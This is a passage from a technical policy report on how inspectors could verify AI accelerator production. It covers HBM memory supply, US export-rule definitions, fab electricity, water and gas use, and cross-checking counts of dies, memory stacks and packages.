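If all four groups arrived at a DRAM maker, that would be strong evidence of HBM production. The most similar product is memory for large servers, in which makers join a few DDR5 dies with TSVs. Those dies need hundreds of TSVs rather than the thousands in HBM, so a plant making them would need much less etching and plating.

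The number of bonders limits output. Making a million 12-die stacks a month takes 12 million die placements. If a thermocompression bonder places 400 dies an hour and runs three quarters of the time (both assumed), it makes 216,000 placements a month, so the plant needs 56 bonders. A million stacks would supply 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

HBM wafer processing and packaging may happen at different sites. SK hynix planned to start processing HBM wafers at its M15X fab in February 2026 and is building a separate $12.9 billion HBM packaging plant, due at the end of 2027, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week in Review*. China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, has its wafer fabs in Hefei and Beijing and planned its HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, as DIGITIMES reported in 2025. An inspector who visited only the wafer fabs might see new etching and plating tools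 but no bonders.

### Who makes HBM, and how much each accelerator carries

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. SK hynix had 12-die HBM4 in production by August 2026 and was qualifying a 16-die version. Micron says its 12-die HBM4 stack holds 36 GB and transfers more than 2,800 GB a second. The HBM4 standard allows stacks of up to 64 GB.

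The number of stacks per accelerator varies by a factor of three among current products.

| Accelerator | HBM stacks | Generation | Total memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | HBM4 | 288 |
| AMD MI450 series | 12 | HBM4 | 432 |
| Google TPU v7 | 8 | HBM3E | 192 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 4 | HBM3E | 144 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 | Mostly HBM2E | 128 |

An accelerator's memory takes more wafers to make than its logic. A Rubin with 12-die stacks contains 96 DRAM dies. About 446 HBM4 dies fit on a wafer, so the 32 Rubins from one logic wafer need about seven memory wafers before losses. A country could not easily hide that much production in a small part of another fab.

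### Chinese production

In October 2026 CXMT was planning to start making HBM3E even though as few as 20 percent of its chips were usable, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Popa puts the yield at 20 to 30 percent and the start within two months. At that yield, CXMT would need 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK hynix for the same number of good stacks. The planned start is still earlier than DIGITIMES forecast a year before, when it expected CXMT to finish developing HBM3E in 2027.

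CXMT was also converting about 20 percent of its DRAM output to HBM, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, which relays a Korean report. DIGITIMES put CXMT's total 2026 capacity at up to 300,000 wafers a month, so the converted part would be up to 60,000. That would make about 13 million good stacks a year if each wafer holds 580 dies (assuming 110 mm² each), each stack has eight dies, and a quarter of the stacks work.

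The published estimates are far lower. AI Frontiers guessed in February that all Chinese makers together would produce about 7 million stacks in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators. (It calls them dies, but its arithmetic only works if they are stacks.) Epoch AI, in a later report on Huawei's chips, expects CXMT and XMC, another Chinese memory maker, to supply enough HBM for about 240,000 accelerators. The most likely explanation is that much of the converted capacity started late or is not yet producing stacks that customers accept. An inspector should therefore be wary of estimating HBM output from the number of converted wafers.

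Most Chinese accelerators so far have used foreign HBM. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the United States announced controls in December 2024, and that Chinese companies bought 7 million more in the month before the rules took effect. Together these would be enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

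### How US export rules define HBM

The December 2024 rule from BIS (2024) controls any memory stack with more than 2 GB per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area, whether or not it is called "HBM" or follows the industry standard. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit.

The threshold falls in a wide gap between HBM and graphics memory. HBM2E moves 460 GB a second from about 110 mm², or 4.2 GB/s per mm², and HBM4 reaches about 14.5. A chip of GDDR7, the memory on current gaming cards, moves about 112 GB a second from a 168 mm² package, or 0.7 GB/s per mm². An inspector can measure the area with a ruler but would need a data sheet or a tester for the bandwidth.

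A second definition covers the factories that make advanced DRAM, and BIS loosened its limits in January 2025 so that it would catch more of them. A DRAM chip now counts as advanced if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its memory cell is smaller than 0.0026 µm² (previously 0.0019).
- It stores more than 0.20 gigabits per mm² (previously 0.288).
- It has more than 3,000 TSVs per die, a condition that BIS added.

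BIS had taken the old limits from an industry roadmap and found that they did not cover some memory in production. CXMT's DDR5 is probably an example, since TechInsights measured its density at about 0.24 gigabits per mm², between the old limit and the new one.

Ordinary modern PC memory also meets the first two conditions, so meeting them shows that a factory is advanced but not that it makes HBM. The TSV count distinguishes HBM from PC memory, and it can be checked on a wafer before anyone stacks the dies. A high-resolution X-ray should show the copper columns without destroying the die.

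In January 2026 BIS added a measure for whole accelerators. It now reviews licence applications for China case by case if a chip's total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB a second and its processing power is below a separate limit, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B300, at 8,000 GB a second, does not. An accelerator that keeps its data in on-chip memory has almost no DRAM bandwidth, so only the limit on processing power could disqualify it.

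### Counting deliveries

The CoWoS plant in the earlier example makes 170,000 packages a month, so it would need 1.36 million HBM stacks a month if each package takes eight. Without their trays, those stacks would fill about 150 litres, roughly the volume of a bathtub, so inspectors could not track deliveries by watching lorries from outside. They would have to open or seal the boxes at the door and compare them with the memory maker's shipping records.

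The companies already have good reason to count HBM, because memory makes up much of what they spend on accelerator components. Epoch AI estimates that for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory's share of this spending rose from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. If every cost estimate were wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges for the two dates would overlap (42 to 62 percent and 54 to 73 percent), but the rise is probably real because such errors would tend to affect both dates alike. However, higher memory prices would raise this share even if accelerators carried no more memory.

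US export rules already require a count of HBM stacks in one situation. A licence exception in BIS's 2024 rule lets a memory maker from the United States or an allied country send some older HBM to an outside packaging site in China. The site must return the finished chips, and the memory maker must check that they contain as many stacks as it sent. A gap of more than 1 percent is a red flag that stops further shipments until the memory maker explains it. If it cannot, it must report the gap to BIS within 60 days. An international agreement could copy this procedure, but a 1 percent tolerance at the plant described above would allow 13,600 stacks to go missing each month, enough for 1,700 accelerators.

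Inspectors would need to count HBM inside finished packages as well as loose stacks. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly got Samsung HBM into China by attaching it loosely to very simple processors. The rules allowed these packages in, and buyers could then remove the memory. AI Frontiers cites SemiAnalysis's judgement that this trade has stopped. Inspectors would also need an opening inventory, because a plant with a year's supply in storage can make accelerators without receiving any deliveries.

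### Accelerators that do without HBM

SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* found that all the leading accelerators for generative AI used HBM. That is no longer true of Huawei's. The company planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR in 2026, half of the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects from it this year. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1,600 GB a second, half that of the older 910C. Huawei built it for prefill, the first stage of running a model, when the chip processes the user's input. Prefill needs a lot of calculation but less memory traffic than generating the answer.

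Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones. Its main evidence is a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026). Under the US definition, the 950PR's memory, at 1,600 GB a second, counts as HBM unless it covers at least 800 mm². An inspector with one 950PR could measure that area in minutes.

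Other accelerators use graphics memory, LPDDR or memory on the processor die itself.

| Accelerator | Memory | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Probably close to LPDDR | Running models |
| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR | Running models |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 | Running models, graphics |
| Groq LPU | On-chip | Running models |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | On-chip | Training and running models |

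An HBM-based check would miss half of Huawei's accelerators this year. Those missed account for about 43 percent of the company's computing power, counting each 950PR as half an Nvidia H100. The check would miss a much smaller share worldwide. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million accelerators, each with far more computing power, so the 950PR makes up about 10 percent of the two companies' combined units but under 2 percent of their computing power. Including the smaller products in the table would raise those shares somewhat, while including Google's, Amazon's and AMD's HBM-based accelerators would lower them.

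Cerebras could become a larger exception. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing. At about 23 kilowatts for each wafer-sized chip, that would take about 30,000 wafers over several years. The four big designers used about 400,000 wafers in 2025. OpenAI wants the Cerebras systems for fast answers, but the chips can also train models.

The absence of HBM is therefore weaker evidence in China than elsewhere that a line is not making accelerators. In the earlier example, seeing no HBM lowered the probability that a line makes accelerators from 50 percent to 5 percent, assuming that 95 percent of accelerator lines use HBM. If only half do, as Huawei's mix suggests, the probability falls only to 34 percent. Checking for HBM works better for an agreement that limits only training, since most accelerators without HBM are for running models.

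## Electricity, water, gases and chemicals

Checking for HBM misses accelerators that don't use it, but every wafer needs electricity, water and gas. These arrive by cable, pipe and lorry, so an inspector can measure them without seeing the chips. The measurements are a good guide to how busy a fab is, but a poor one to which chips it is making.

### What one wafer uses

Each round of printing, etching and deposition uses electricity to run the vacuum pumps and the heaters or plasmas that drive the reactions. It also uses ultrapure water, which has had nearly all salts, particles and organic matter removed, to rinse the wafer. A fab's electricity and water use therefore follows the number of wafers multiplied by the number of layers on each. *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in?* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2022) reports that at 16 Taiwanese makers of chips and other electronic components,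 electricity use grew by 8.9 percent a year and water use by 6.1 percent between 2015 and 2020, and both closely tracked production volume.

The *2025 Sustainability Report* from TSMC puts the company's average consumption in 2025 at 34.7 kWh of electricity and 153 litres of tap water per wafer-layer, meaning one 300 mm wafer going through the steps for one mask. Multiplying these figures by the mask counts given earlier gives rough totals per wafer.

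| Process | Masks | Electricity (kWh per wafer) | Tap water (litres per wafer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16 nm | 60 | 2,080 | 9,200 |
| TSMC 7 nm, without EUV | 87 | 3,020 | 13,300 |
| TSMC 5 nm | 81 | 2,810 | 12,400 |

These figures count every layer equally and spread the consumption of research labs and half-empty new fabs over all of TSMC's output. TSMC does not publish them by node. Chao, in *TSMC's renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan's AI chip advantage at risk*, urges it to set such indicators, though for climate reasons. One average for all nodes is defensible, because Rolin (2025), in *The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing*, finds that the carbon footprint per mask layer and square centimetre stays fairly stable from one node to the next.

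imec estimates the same quantities from the bottom up. Its virtual fab is a computer model that goes through a process recipe step by step and adds up the time, power, gas and water that each tool needs. The imaginary fab starts 60,000 wafers a month and keeps its tools busy 70 percent of the time. In a 2020 version, which added up the electricity of the process steps alone, imec found that a 2 nm wafer needs 3.46 times as much electricity as a 28 nm wafer and 2.3 times as much ultrapure water.

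Later versions also include the building. imec (2025) estimates that making a 2 nm wafer emits about 1,600 kg of CO₂ equivalent, of which electricity can account for 60 percent. Rolin gives an industry average of 500 grams per kWh, which puts electricity use at about 1,900 kWh per wafer. The same conversion applied to Rolin's breakdown for a 28 nm wafer gives roughly 900 kWh.

TSMC's average implies 2,810 kWh for a 5 nm wafer, about 50% more than imec's model implies for a more advanced one. This gap is unsurprising because the model describes a well-run fab at a steady pace, while TSMC was bringing several new fabs into operation. An inspector who used a foreign fab's electricity bill and a published average to calculate how many wafers it starts could easily be wrong by that much, and would do better to measure consumption at the site while counting wafers.

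Gases and chemicals are harder to sum up in one number. Etching tools use fluorinated gases such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄), and fabs clean their deposition chambers with nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃). Helium carries heat away from the wafers. Wet cleaning uses acids, solvents and ozone, and accounts for about half the chemicals in imec's 2 nm model.

Waste gives a rough idea of how much material a fab uses. TSMC produced 1.34 million tonnes of waste in 2025, much of it spent acids, solvents and sludge. That is about 1.6 kg per wafer-layer. At that rate, a 5 nm wafer would account for about 130 kg, roughly a thousand times the weight of the blank silicon.

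### The load that continues without wafers

Fans constantly push filtered air through a clean room and chillers remove the heat, even when the fab is not processing wafers. Gallagher's *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* puts the share of electricity used outside the process tools at 40 to 50 percent. In Rolin's 28 nm example, the tools use about half of the electricity, chillers use a little under a fifth, and clean-room air, water purification, compressed air and similar services use the rest.

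The tools' half of the electricity use doesn't vary entirely with production either. TSMC used to keep its backup scrubbers, which heat waste gases to break them down, at 700 to 1,000 °C in case the main units failed. It saved 85 GWh by letting 2,444 units idle at a lower temperature.

A simple model of a fab's monthly electricity use is

E = F + e × W × L

where F is the fixed load, W is wafer starts, L is mask layers per wafer, and e is the extra electricity per wafer-layer. A 5 nm line with 25,000 wafer starts a month processes about 2 million wafer-layers. At TSMC's average it uses 70 GWh a month, which is a steady 98 MW. If half of that is fixed, F is 35 GWh and e is about 17 kWh.

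Halving wafer starts on this line would lower its power draw to 73 MW, rather than by half to 49 MW, and a 10 percent cut in wafer starts would lower it by 5 percent. An inspector who assumed that power draw was proportional to wafer starts would therefore underestimate every change in production by half.

The model also shows that electricity use cannot distinguish a line making more wafers from one making more complicated wafers. The line's 25,000 wafers at 81 masks have the same total number of wafer-layers as 33,750 wafers at the 60 masks of a 16 nm process. A fab could declare the 16 nm wafers and make the more complicated ones without any visible difference in its electricity bill.

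A fab's fixed load is largest relative to its output when the fab is new. Seven sites that TSMC was still qualifying for production took about 20 percent of its tap water in 2025. Without them, the company's average would have been 122 litres per wafer-layer instead of 153. TSMC's 3 nm process used a third less electricity per wafer-layer in its second year than in its first. If half the first year's load was fixed, tripling output would explain that drop, though TSMC also improved its tools. Falling consumption per wafer at a new fab is therefore normal and is not a sign that the product has changed.

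### How EUV and multiple patterning show up

Most fab tools draw 5 to 50 kW, according to Rolin, while an EUV scanner can draw up to about 1 MW. The scanner makes its light by firing a powerful laser at tin droplets, and nearly all the energy turns into heat that cooling water must carry away.

ASML measured 5.5 kWh per wafer pass on its NXE:3800E EUV scanner in 2025, according to its *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation*. In Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*, an ASML executive puts current speeds at about 220 wafers an hour, at which the scanner would draw about 1.2 MW. According to imec's 2020 study, an EUV scanner draws about ten times as much power as a DUV scanner, so a DUV scanner would draw around 120 kW, and a meter on the power cable is enough to tell them apart.

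Dividing a scanner's electricity use by 5.5 kWh per wafer pass gives a rough count of passes, which an inspector could compare with the exposure logs. A scanner that used 230,000 kWh in a month would have made about 42,000 passes, a rate of about half a million a year. The estimate would be a little high because the scanner also draws power while idle.

The conversion factor needs regular updating, because an inspector still using the 2024 figure of 5.9 kWh would undercount by 7 percent. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a 1,000-watt light source that the company demonstrated in April 2025, and an ASML executive expects 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade. TSMC has cut the peak power of its EUV scanners by 44 percent without losing capacity, and measured savings of up to 8 percent of their annual energy use.

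The same scanners are hard to detect in a whole site's electricity use. At 5 nm, 14 EUV passes use 77 kWh per wafer, less than 3 percent of the 2,810 kWh each wafer needs. On the 98 MW line, the scanners together draw about 2.7 MW on average.

EUV scanners also need a steady supply of hydrogen. At low pressure inside the light source, hydrogen reacts with stray tin and turns it into a gas that pumps can remove before it coats the mirrors. ASML's headline environmental figures don't include hydrogen, so an inspector would have to measure the flow on the first visit. Assuming each scanner uses 300 litres a minute, the nine scanners that the 5 nm line needs at an ordinary pace would use about 350 kg a day, roughly one lorry-load of compressed gas. Hydrogen deliveries to the site are weak evidence of EUV, because furnaces and epitaxy tools use hydrogen too. A hydrogen pipe that feeds a scanner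 is much stronger evidence, because DUV scanners don't need hydrogen.

A fab that makes 7 nm chips without EUV buys more etch gas per wafer, and more NF₃ to clean the deposition chambers, because multiple patterning adds etches and films. It probably also uses more electricity. imec calculated in 2020 that EUV needed to run at 110 wafers an hour to match the energy use of quadruple patterning, and current EUV scanners run at twice that speed.

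An inspector at a Chinese fab could compare gas purchases with declared wafer starts. If a line that declares 28 nm chips buys several times as much CF₄ and NF₃ per declared wafer as other 28 nm lines, it may be making finer chips, or more chips than it declares. Its recipes may also be wasteful, so the inspector would need to look at the etching tools next.

### What TSVs and packaging add

Making TSVs uses fluorinated gas for deep etching, copper for plating and slurry for polishing. Plating also leaves a copper film across the whole wafer, which the polisher removes. At an assumed thickness of 3 micrometres, the film weighs about 1.9 grams, far more than the copper that stays in the holes. A packaging plant that processes 10,000 silicon interposer wafers a month would send about 19 kg of copper to waste treatment each month.

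Thinning produces much more waste. Grinding an interposer wafer from nearly 800 micrometres to 100 removes about 110 grams of silicon, so the same plant would wash away 1.1 tonnes of silicon dust a month. The amount of dust is a fair measure of how many wafers the plant thins, but manufacturers also thin wafers for phone processors and flash memory. *ForgetMeNot* (Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues, 2025) lists wafer thinning among the steps that release fluorinated gases, because plants often clean the back of the thinned wafer with a fluorine plasma.

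Copper use is a more useful sign at a memory fab than at a logic fab. DRAM has only a few wiring layers, compared with well over ten on an advanced logic die, so adding TSVs should raise copper use by a much larger proportion. A sharp rise at a plant with steady wafer starts would be a good reason to look for HBM, although stacked server memory would also cause a smaller rise.

Inspectors might be able to track copper without a sensor. TSMC sorts its waste water and spent liquids into 39 streams, with separate ones for copper and cobalt, and recovers both metals as solid bars. At a plant with such a system, an inspector could weigh the bars and compare the total with the declared number of wafers.

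Underfill, the resin that plants apply under the dies, is a weaker sign of AI accelerator production because each package needs only a little and many ordinary chips need it too. Measures per wafer-layer don't suit packaging plants, because an interposer has few mask layers and much of the work is bonding, moulding and testing.

### Changing from phone dies to AI dies

No published measurement compares the electricity, water or gas used to make phone processors and accelerators on the same process. If the 5 nm line switches from phone processors to accelerators and keeps the same number of wafer starts, the change in consumption has to be estimated from its likely causes.

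**Wiring layers.** If the accelerator has two more upper wiring layers than the phone chip, and each takes two masks, the wafer needs four more masks. At TSMC's average electricity use per mask, these would use 139 kWh, or 5 percent of the wafer's electricity. The share is probably closer to 2.5 percent, because the clean room and chillers run anyway. The extra masks would add at most 5 percent to the wafer's tap water use.

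**Exposure dose.** The dose is the amount of light that the resist needs. A foundry sets it for its process, so it should hardly vary between customers. Imec recently cut the dose for one EUV pattern by 18 percent. If a scanner's energy use fell in proportion to the dose, the same cut on all 14 EUV layers would save 14 kWh, or 0.5 percent of the total.

**Fields per wafer.** A scanner exposes a wafer in about 118 fields if each holds six phone dies, or 87 if each holds one H100. It makes fewer stops on the H100 wafer but exposes the same total area. Lithography uses about 106 kWh per wafer, 77 for EUV and 29 for DUV. The DUV figure is based on scanners that draw a tenth of the power of EUV scanners and process 275 wafers an hour. Even if all lithography electricity fell in proportion to the number of fields, the H100 wafer would save about 28 kWh, or 1 percent of the total electricity used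 to make it.

Testing a wafer of 63 accelerator dies at 700 watts each for five minutes (an assumed time) would take less than 4 kWh. Testing a wafer of 640 phone dies at a few watts each would take almost no electricity. The difference is about 0.1 percent of the electricity used to make a wafer, and the fab's meter won't record it if a contractor tests the wafers elsewhere.

| Cause | Effect of switching to AI dies | Change in electricity per wafer |
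|---|---|---|
| Two more wiring layers | Increase | 2.5 to 5 percent |
| Exposure dose | Probably none | Up to 0.5 percent either way |
| Fewer fields | Decrease | Up to 1 percent |
| Wafer test | Increase | About 0.1 percent |

In total, switching the line to AI dies would probably raise electricity use per wafer by 1 to 5 percent, or by at most about 1 percent if only a quarter of its wafers changed product. Replacing a budget phone processor with an expensive one could raise it by a similar amount. TSMC's company-wide average fell by 6 percent between 2024 and 2025 without such a switch, and its 3 nm process improved by far more in a single year.

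Copper use might change more. If a die goes from 15 wiring layers to 17, copper use rises by about 13 percent, and by more if the new layers are thick ones near the top. The increase could be visible in the waste stream of a line that switched completely to AI accelerators, but on a mixed line it would shrink to a few percent. An expensive phone chip could produce the same change.

This is consistent with the common claim that AI chips take far more energy to make than phone chips, because that claim is about energy per chip. Before counting defects, dividing a wafer's 2,810 kWh among 63 large dies gives 45 kWh each, compared with 4.4 kWh each for 640 phone dies. The model in *ForgetMeNot* also works per chip, estimating emissions from die area. A fab's meters record the energy used to process whole wafers, and each wafer takes about the same amount however many dies are cut from it.

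The pattern of electricity use over a year might be more informative than its level. Phone makers launch many of their main models in autumn, so their chip orders tend to build up in the months before, while demand for accelerators is less seasonal. If a line's electricity use peaked every summer and then became flat, the line might have changed customers. However, a foundry could also fill the gaps between phone orders with laptop or server chips, so this change would only justify further investigation.

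### Where to measure

The best place to measure depends on what the inspector wants to find out.

| Place | What it could reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on one tool | Whether the tool is running, roughly how many wafers it processes, whether a scanner is EUV or DUV | Says nothing about the design |
| Site substation | A stopped line, a new building, a large change in wafer starts | More wafers look the same as more layers |
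| Gas deliveries | New EUV scanners, more etching and deposition per wafer | Stockpiles hide changes in use |
| Waste water | Copper from TSVs, cobalt from fine wiring | Treatment upgrades change the readings |
| Exhaust | Whether etching has started or stopped | Scrubbers destroy most of the gas |
| Satellite heat images | A working or idle fab, a new building | Too coarse for single tools |

Meters on individual tools give the most detail, so owners will resist them. Second-by-second readings from an etching tool would show the length of each step in the recipe, which is a trade secret. Daily totals would hide the steps but still show how busy the tool was.

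Substation data is easier to get. TSMC takes part in a scheme in Taiwan that matches renewable electricity to each fab's demand in 15-minute intervals, so detailed records of its fabs' demand already exist. On the 98 MW line, a substation meter would easily show a stoppage, and probably a 10 percent change in wafer starts if it lasted long enough. Adding one EUV scanner would raise the line's demand by about 1 percent, which would be hard to notice.

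Waste water can help to identify the process node as well as the volume. Fabs use cobalt mainly in the fine wiring and contacts of advanced chips, so a plant that declares only mature nodes should have to explain any cobalt in its waste water. TSMC has already let outside auditors into the waste-water and chemical areas of its plants, though to check how it manages water rather than what it makes. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *AWS 000412 TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025) describes a three-day visit to a packaging plant in May 2025, when auditors checked the waste-water plant, the purification system and the chemical and hazardous-waste stores. Its *AWS G 00038 TSMC Hsinchu Fab5 Fab12A Certification Report* (2025) describes a similar four-day visit to two Hsinchu fabs that March.

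Exhaust measurements are less reliable. TSMC destroys 96 percent of its fluorinated gases before release, so a sensor in the chimney detects only the remaining 4 percent. If the company raised the figure to 98 percent, the reading would halve with no change in production. Basu Roy and colleagues report that their model comes within 5 percent of measured emissions, and they show how to adjust it to a particular fab using public release records. The model could help an inspector check declared production if the inspector also knows how well the fab's scrubbers destroy these gases.

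Nearly all the electricity that enters a fab leaves as heat, which satellites can help detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but might fail below that. A 98 MW fab is far above the threshold, though the method may not work exactly the same way for fabs. Large sites such as TSMC's Fab 18 have several production buildings close together, which makes it harder to assign the heat to one line.

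Utility readings are most convincing when a line has stopped completely. An operator who halts production but wants to protect the tools will keep the clean-room air and cooling running, so the 98 MW line would still draw about 49 MW. An inspector who saw only the power reading could mistake this for a fab working at a reduced rate. But hydrogen to the scanners, etch gas, and copper in the waste water should all fall to almost nothing within days. If they do, the inspector can be confident that the line is not processing wafers.

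### Seasons, upgrades and the helium shortage

Hot weather raises a fab's electricity use because its chillers work harder. If chillers take a little under a fifth of the fab's electricity and use a third more in summer than in winter (an assumed difference), total use rises by about 6 percent, which is more than the estimated effect of switching from phone dies to AI dies. Cooling towers also evaporate more water in the heat, so the rise in water use can look like further evidence of a switch. An inspector should compare July with the previous July, and allow for an unusually hot year.

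Recycling can change a fab's tap-water use much more. TSMC recovered 319 million cubic metres of water in 2025, 12 percent more than the year before and two and a half times the 127 million it took from the tap. A new reclaimed-water plant in Kaohsiung is due to supply Fab 22 with 25,500 cubic metres a day from 2026. That equals the tap water that two and a half of the 5 nm lines in the example would use, so a meter that counted only tap water could show a large drop in consumption with no change in output. Reclaimed water has also let TSMC cut its use of some water-treatment chemicals by more than 20 percent. At its Nanjing fab, changes to treatment and cooling-water additives reduced phosphorus discharges by over 45 percent.

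Engineers also change recipes to save gas and water. In an imec test, pulsing gas into the etch chamber cut CF₄ use by 98 percent in one step. A new way of cleaning the back of the wafer halved that step's water use. Gallagher estimates that similar savings in a tenth of a 28 nm fab's wet steps would total about 40 litres of water and 6 kWh per wafer. An operator could tell inspectors about such changes in advance, and the inspectors could confirm them by taking measurements at the tool before and after.

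Shortages are harder to plan for. The Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off Qatar's helium, about 30 percent of world supply (Marketplace, 2026, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*). Helium has no affordable substitute in chipmaking. Taiwan was especially exposed because it got nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*). In October the United States added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

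The shortage has affected companies differently. Marketplace reports that one of three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, restricted its deliveries. SK Hynix said it had enough stock and varied suppliers, and that there was almost no chance the shortage would affect it. A chemist Marketplace interviewed had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

In an ordinary year, a fall in helium deliveries might mean that a fab was processing fewer wafers. In 2026 it could equally mean that the supplier was rationing helium, or that the fab was using up its stock or had started recycling. A sudden rise could mean that the fab was stockpiling before the next cut. Tungsten, which fabs use in contacts and some wiring, poses the same problem, because Chinese export restrictions and military demand had more than doubled its price by March, according to Semiconductor Engineering.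 An inspector who sees a change in either supply should check electricity use and deliveries of gases that are not in short supply. If a fab receives a third less helium but its power use and NF₃ deliveries are steady, it is almost certainly making as many wafers as before.

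## Checking that dies, memory stacks and packages add up

A fab's meters show roughly how many wafers it processes, but not how many accelerators are made from them. Inspectors can work that out by comparing counts from several sites. Every accelerator of a given model uses the same number of logic dies and HBM stacks, the same area of interposer and one substrate, so if the fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant all report honestly, their numbers have to agree. Someone hiding accelerators would have to falsify several companies' records by matching amounts, and some of those companies may be in another country.

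### One month's parts

Suppose a fab ships 10,000 logic wafers a month to a packaging plant. Each wafer holds 63 dies the size of an H100's, according to the dies-per-wafer formula. Suppose also that the die yield is 70 percent, near the middle of Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85 percent. The plant makes one product with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, like Nvidia's Rubin, and fits 16 packages on an interposer wafer.

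| Item | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Die sites | 10,000 × 63 | 630,000 |
| Good dies | 70% of die sites | 441,000 |
| Packages started | 441,000 ÷ 2 | 220,500 |
| HBM stacks | 220,500 × 8 | 1,764,000 |
| Interposer wafers | 220,500 ÷ 16 | about 13,800 |
| Substrates | One per package | 220,500 |
| Good packages | 97% of packages started | about 213,900 |

The 97 percent yield is the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for CoWoS-S, 95 to 99 percent. It may be too high for Rubin, which uses CoWoS-L, because Epoch AI assumes a lower yield for that process.

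Each kind of part comes from a different supplier with its own records, so inspectors can often use the location of a gap to work out where to look next.

| Mismatch | Ordinary explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The fab ships more dies than the packager uses | Dies waiting in stock | A second, undeclared packager |
| The packager uses more dies than the fab declares | Old stock | An undeclared fab, or a fab that understates its yield |
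| More than eight HBM stacks arrive per package | The packager is building up stock | Packages missing from the records |
| Fewer than eight arrive | Old stock, or a model with less memory | An undeclared memory supplier |
| Too many interposer wafers or substrates | Breakage, or orders for server processors | Packages missing from the records |
| Too few packages reach final test | Packages still in production | Packages removed before anyone counts them |

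Most of the ordinary explanations for a mismatch involve stock or timing. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks (range 8 to 14) before the finished accelerator ships. If output is growing by 10 percent a month and an inspector gets the delay wrong by two weeks, the counts will differ by about 5 percent, or 11,000 packages, even though nothing is missing. Inspectors would therefore need to count stock at every visit and check that the opening stock plus deliveries, minus parts used and scrapped, equals the closing stock. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium.

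### How much a fab can hide in its yield

In the example, each percentage point of die yield adds 6,300 good dies a month, enough for 3,150 packages. If inspectors knew only that the yield was between 50 and 85 percent, a fab could achieve 85, declare 50 and hide 220,500 dies a month, enough for about 110,000 accelerators. If they knew the yield to within 5 points, the fab could still hide 31,500 dies a month, enough for 15,750 accelerators. Random variation matters far less. If defects struck dies independently, it would typically change the monthly total of good dies by about 360.

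The other parts are harder to hide. A plant secretly making 10,000 extra accelerators a month would need 20,000 dies, equal to only 3.2 points of yield. But it would also need 80,000 HBM stacks, 625 interposer wafers and 10,000 substrates. The memory maker tests its stacks before shipping them, so inspectors can count them without guessing a yield. The 1 percent tolerance in the US rule on HBM would hide only about 2,200 accelerators a month at this plant. The memory count is therefore about seven times as sensitive as the die count, as long as the plant has no other source of HBM.

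Inspectors could also rely less on the declared yield by counting failed dies. Each wafer has 63 die sites, so a fab that declares 441,000 good dies from 10,000 wafers should have 189,000 bad ones. The fab might hide good dies among the rejects and remove them later, but inspectors could check for this by retesting a random sample. If 5 percent of the rejects worked, a sample of 100 would include at least one working die 99 percent of the time. If only 1 percent worked, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

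A die that fails the test for one accelerator may still count as good for another, because designers often switch off a few faulty blocks and sell the die in a cheaper product. The inspectors and the operator would therefore have to agree on a test for each product.

Another check uses the yield of other chips made on the same line. A common approximation is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where Y is yield, D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI, in its report on Huawei, gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor that yields 70 percent. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would yield only 12 percent.

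For the fab above, the formula predicts that 100 mm² phone dies would yield 96 percent if the accelerator dies actually yield 70 percent, and 92 percent if the accelerator dies yield 50 percent. An inspector would therefore have to measure phone-die yields very accurately to catch a 20-point lie about accelerator yield. The formula is also crude, because defects cluster and designers build spare circuits into large dies, so an inspector could use it to detect only grossly false claims.

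### From sales back to wafers

Epoch AI makes the same calculation in the other direction, because it can estimate sales but cannot count parts in factories. It estimates how many of each accelerator the designers sold, adds unsold stock, and moves the total back by a few weeks to when the factories used the parts. It then converts accelerators into parts:

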